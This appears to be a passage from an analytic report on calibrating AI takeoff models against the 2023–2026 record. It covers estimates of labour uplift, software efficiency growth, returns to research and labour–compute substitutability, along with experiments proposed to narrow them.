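| AI's effect on overall progress at a leading company, late 2026 | 1.15x to 1.45x | 1.2x to 2.1x | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
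| Labour uplift behind that effect | 1.6x to 4x (April 2026) | 2x to 20x or more (October 2026) | The same assessment and staff polls |
| Growth of software efficiency | 1.3x to 2x a year | 1.5x to 10x a year | Training studies, benchmark indices, prices |
| Return to research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.45 to 2.5 | Growth of software efficiency and of research staff |
| Substitutability of labour and experimental compute (ρ) | Anything from no substitution to above 0 | Probably not the lowest values | Anthropic's acceleration without faster compute growth |
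| Effective compute for full automation, with 2020 algorithms | About 10^36 FLOP, very uncertain | Above roughly 10^30 FLOP | What today's systems still can't do |
| Gap between 20% and full automation | 10-fold to 10^8-fold | Unchanged | None yet |

The old range for investment runs from what companies were already spending to the level in GATE's default run. The new upper end is twice the four largest firms' spending, to allow for other companies. Training compute grew faster than Davidson assumed, but there had been little uncertainty about its growth beforehand.

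The ranges for AI's effect on progress, labour uplift and software efficiency are much wider now than before. Uplift rose so quickly in 2026 that forecasters had little time to measure it. The range for software efficiency widened because researchers now measure several things under that name. Some estimate the compute needed to train a system of a given ability, and others the compute needed to run one. Tadepalli's main source, a study by Gundlach and co-workers, uses the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. Tadepalli pools this with three estimates from training and gets 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The old range was narrow because modellers relied on a few early estimates,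 most of which were too low.

The last two rows concern levels of automation that AI hasn't reached. At the observed growth rates, the largest systems of October 2026 had between 5 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP of effective compute in Davidson's units. They couldn't do all cognitive work, so the compute required for that must be higher, but the record doesn't show how much higher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that the rate and ceiling of research automation dominate the output of Davidson's model. The record therefore barely reduces the uncertainty about the most influential parameters.

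### Why data fix combinations and not single values

The following arithmetic is illustrative. Suppose that a company's progress becomes 1.9 times as fast and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, METR's central estimates for Anthropic as Infobae reported them. AI alone then raises the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72 times the old one. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must become m times as fast, where

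0.5 + 0.5m = 1.72

so m is 2.44. Now let the speed-up of software equal labour uplift raised to a power k, which is small if research depends mostly on experimental compute or if researchers duplicate one another's work:

uplift^k = 2.44

This is one equation with two unknowns, k and the uplift. The uplift would have to be 6x at k = 0.5 and about 20x at k = 0.3. If the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported were true, k would be about 0.36. The other columns of the table repeat the calculation for the two ends of METR's range.

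| k | Uplift if progress is 1.3x as fast | Uplift if 1.9x | Uplift if 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2x | 6x | 18x |
| 0.36 | 3x | 12x | 54x |
| 0.3 | 3.7x | 20x | 120x |

A better measurement of Anthropic's progress would show which column is right, but not which row. The values also depend on how one divides the credit between AI and other causes. Dividing the total pace of 1.9x by the 1.18x due to other causes gives an AI effect of 1.61x, and the middle column then runs from about 5x to 14x.

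Choosing a row requires a separate measurement of uplift, and the best one available is METR's second developer trial. METR (2026) estimated that developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. That is an uplift of 1.2x, with an interval from 0.9x to 1.6x. The estimated saving for newly recruited developers was 4%, and its interval also included no effect. The participants were open-source developers using the tools of late 2025, so the trial can't establish the uplift among Anthropic's researchers a year later.

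GATE's defaults illustrate the same problem with λ and β. According to *GATE*, the most reliable estimates are of the ratio λ/β. The paper therefore takes a ratio of 1.25 from earlier research, assumes that λ is 0.4 for research labour, and divides to get 0.32 for its version of β. Values of 0.8 and 0.64 would fit the same steady growth. Under full automation with a fixed stock of chips, however, the gap λ − β would be 0.16 instead of 0.08, and the acceleration would be twice as sharp.

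Whether software alone could cause an explosion also depends on the product of r and labour's weight in research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill put compute's weight at about two thirds, based on its share of spending, which leaves one third for labour. If labour and compute combine as in Kwa's equation and the stock of chips is fixed, r must be multiplied by that third. All their central estimates of r then fall below the threshold of 1, although most were above it beforehand. If compute's weight were one third instead, the highest estimate, about 1.9, would still be above 1 after the adjustment.

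### When r becomes visible

While people still do much of the research, r has little effect on the feedback loop because better AI adds little labour. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, with 40% of research tasks automated, doubling software efficiency raises the automated share to 46% and labour uplift by 11%, which increases research output by about 2%. Over the same doubling, ideas become harder to find, which cuts the growth rate by 36%. To keep growth steady, more people and chips have to make up nearly all of the difference. METR's figures for Anthropic imply a stronger loop that would offset about 40% of that drag, leaving most of it for other inputs to offset.

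The difference between an r of 0.7 and an r of 2 starts to determine the path of takeoff only under full automation, when doubling software efficiency also doubles research labour. Before that, r appears only as the ratio of growth in software efficiency to growth in research input, and estimates of how fast research input grew are so imprecise that almost any plausible value of r fits.

In all four rows of the table, software efficiency triples every year before automation. After automation, the stock of chips is fixed, research input rises in proportion to software efficiency, β is 0.5, and progress starts at the same pace as before automation.

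| r | Past growth of research input that fits | Gain 6 months after full automation | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.8x a year | 1.7x | 2.8x | 6.7x |
| 1 | 3x a year | 1.7x | 3x | 9x |
| 1.5 | 2.1x a year | 1.8x | 3.6x | 24x |
| 2 | 1.7x a year | 1.9x | 4.9x | infinite after 22 months |

After six months the highest gain is only 12% above the lowest, far less than the error in any current estimate of software efficiency. By two years the paths differ widely. Full automation would probably also cause a sudden jump in the pace of progress, which would be much easier to see. But the size of that jump depends on how much extra labour helps at a given moment (λ), so a large jump could occur even if r is below 1 and progress later slows.

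The same delay makes it hard to estimate r from the acceleration at Anthropic. When research input starts to grow faster, software growth moves gradually towards its new steady rate. If software efficiency is tripling each year, half of that adjustment takes roughly eight months at β = 1 and two years at β = 0.3, the two ends of Kwa's range. The acceleration METR measured was about a year old, so ideas may not yet have become much harder to find. The acceleration is still good evidence that extra labour helps, if AI caused it.

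Google DeepMind concluded in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that returns to software research (r) might be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence was inconclusive. The range for r has narrowed only a little since then.

The Jones equation may be wrong this far from the data. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones wrote it for whole economies, where research inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply them by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in almost no time. Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits what extra research can achieve. Ho and Whitfill think this version handles the problem better but is harder to estimate.

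### Attempts at formal calibration

Nobody appears to have published a full Bayesian fit of a takeoff model, which would weight each set of parameter values by how well it reproduced the 2023–2026 record. Ho and Whitfill used Bayesian inference to estimate only r, from counts of research papers. Tadepalli's paper comes closest to calibrating a whole feedback loop, and it shows which measurements matter most.

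Tadepalli separates two ways AI can improve at research. It can learn to do more of the tasks, or it can do more work per unit of compute on tasks it already does. If AI could do 90% of tasks at almost no cost, people would still have to do the other 10%, which would limit the pace of research. If AI could do every task but never became cheaper to run, a fixed stock of chips would provide a fixed number of AI researchers, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both kinds of improvement to be fast enough.

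The model expresses each requirement as a ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency, it is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. With growth measured in natural logarithms, this is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, the ratio is

(tail index × software's share of horizon growth × horizon growth) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

The tail index describes how quickly long tasks become rare, and σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another. The baseline result is 3.45, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

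Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Unlike a Bayesian fit, the method also keeps draws that contradict the record. The draws are mainly useful for showing how much of the uncertainty would disappear if one input became known exactly.

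| Input | Baseline | Range | Uncertainty it would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 2.5x a year | 1.5x to 7.5x | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 2.4x a year | 1.9x to 3.2x | 11% |
| Tail index of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Substitutability between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 46% | 31% to 71% | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon | 6.9x a year | 4.8x to 10.6x | about 0% |

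METR has measured the time horizon more carefully than anything else on the list, but it has almost no effect on the result. Using METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months instead of the baseline would raise the capability ratio from 3.45 to about 4.1, and efficiency would still be the obstacle to an explosion. The result depends much more on efficiency growth. An explosion occurs in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

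The efficiency ratio is so close to 1 that the choice of research input determines whether it falls above or below 1. Tadepalli counts only staff. Ho and Whitfill's measure, which also includes experimental compute, grew at a rate of about 1.15, and dividing 0.92 by 1.15 gives a ratio of 0.8. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out experimental compute, one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and that the efficiency and staff figures cover different periods.

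The capability ratio is probably too high. With a tail index of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. METR's horizon rose from one hour in February 2025 to at least 16 hours in April 2026, or four doublings, so less than 3% of the work that required people at the start should still have required them at the end. But Anthropic said that AI led only 26% of its research work in August. If we use the rise in that figure from 1% instead of METR's horizons, the capability ratio falls from 3.45 to about 0.96 if the period starts in March, the date Chan and colleagues give, or to about 0.8 if it starts in February. The second condition then fails too, though only narrowly with the March date. Both values may be too low, because "leading" a task is a stricter standard than completing it half the time and AI's share of the work was rising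 quickly. Still, the conclusion that efficiency is the obstacle depends on METR's tasks resembling real research.

Some parameter values look more precise than the information behind them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying international limits on AI, sets one of its takeoff parameters to 0.012348 so that the takeoff lasts 18 months. That duration comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment in a worked example. The paper labels its numbers as a scenario and repeats the main results for a takeoff of 36 months. Calibrating the model to a forecast is useful for comparing policies but provides no evidence about the parameter.

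### Measurements that would narrow the open parameters

Efficiency growth is the most valuable thing to measure, at least in Tadepalli's model. Researchers can measure it directly by giving each new system the same test and recording how much compute it uses to reach a fixed score. The existing estimate infers it from the prices of a small number of open-weight models released over about a year and a half. AI companies could publish this compute figure for their most capable systems, which would also spare researchers from guessing how much of a price cut came from cheaper hardware or lower profits.

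To estimate r, researchers also need better data on research input. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Those reports would still leave out ideas from outside the companies. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which are used in today's language models and owe much to earlier work on computer vision. Academic research probably grew more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise the estimate of r.

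Counting discoveries is one way to measure research output without benchmarks. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tried this for METR in August 2026, using public records of new results in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

Experiments are needed most for estimating the substitutability of labour and compute, because companies have increased the two together. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate. One argument against a strongly negative ρ, which would mean poor substitutability, is that compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. This argument is weaker if the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest training runs, since the number of those per researcher has changed much less.

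Experiments would have to vary labour and compute separately, and by large amounts. The table shows how much research output rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed, assuming the two start with equal weights.

| Increase in labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.40x | 1.37x | 1.33x |
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.8x | 2.3x | 1.8x |
| 100x | 10x | 6.0x | 3.3x | 2.0x |
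| Unlimited | no limit | 32x | 4x | 2x |

Doubling a team's labour would hardly distinguish ρ = 0, which allows unlimited progress, from ρ = −0.2, which caps it at 32x, but a hundredfold change would. A laboratory can't give a team a hundred times as many researchers, but it can give some teams a hundredth of the usual compute, which changes the ratio of labour to compute by the same factor. Output should then fall to 10% of normal at ρ = 0, to 6% at ρ = −0.2 and to 2% at ρ = −1. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets in this way, and also testing whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of compute matters less. Only a few companies could afford the largest of these tests.

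If the same experiment also varied labour, it would help determine k in the worked example. The equation would then need only a good estimate of uplift, which staff surveys are unlikely to provide. METR criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of Anthropic's February survey. In a February note for METR, Kwa suggests instead collecting transcripts of real work with coding agents, then judging how hard each task was and whether the agent succeeded. He also suggests giving older models the work that people now do with newer ones. A trial that randomly assigned an older or a newer model would also spare participants from working without AI, a condition that led many developers to avoid METR's second trial.

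Repeating such measurements over time would show how quickly automation rises with effective compute, which Kwa considers one of the two key uncertainties about timing. Anthropic already has much of the necessary data. Its automation index divides research into 378 task categories, weights them by staff time and rates each one, but Tadepalli notes that the company publishes only the totals. These are too coarse to be of much use. Fitting Kwa's S-shaped curve to the rise from 1% to 26%, and assuming that effective compute grew 13-fold a year, implies that going from 50% to 73% automation would take only 1.4 times as much effective compute, compared with Kwa's range of 4.5 to 67 times. The same two figures therefore imply faster automation than Kwa assumed but slower automation than Tadepalli estimated. Ratings for each category, published every few months, would show whether AI is automating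 hard tasks or only the remaining easy ones.

Those ratings would also give the first direct evidence on the gap between partial and full automation, at least within AI research. If AI's rating on the hardest remaining categories rises steadily, researchers can extrapolate to the point where it could do them all, although a few tasks that don't improve would invalidate the forecast. Until AI reaches that point, researchers will have only a lower limit on the compute required for full automation, and each larger system that still needs people will raise that limit.
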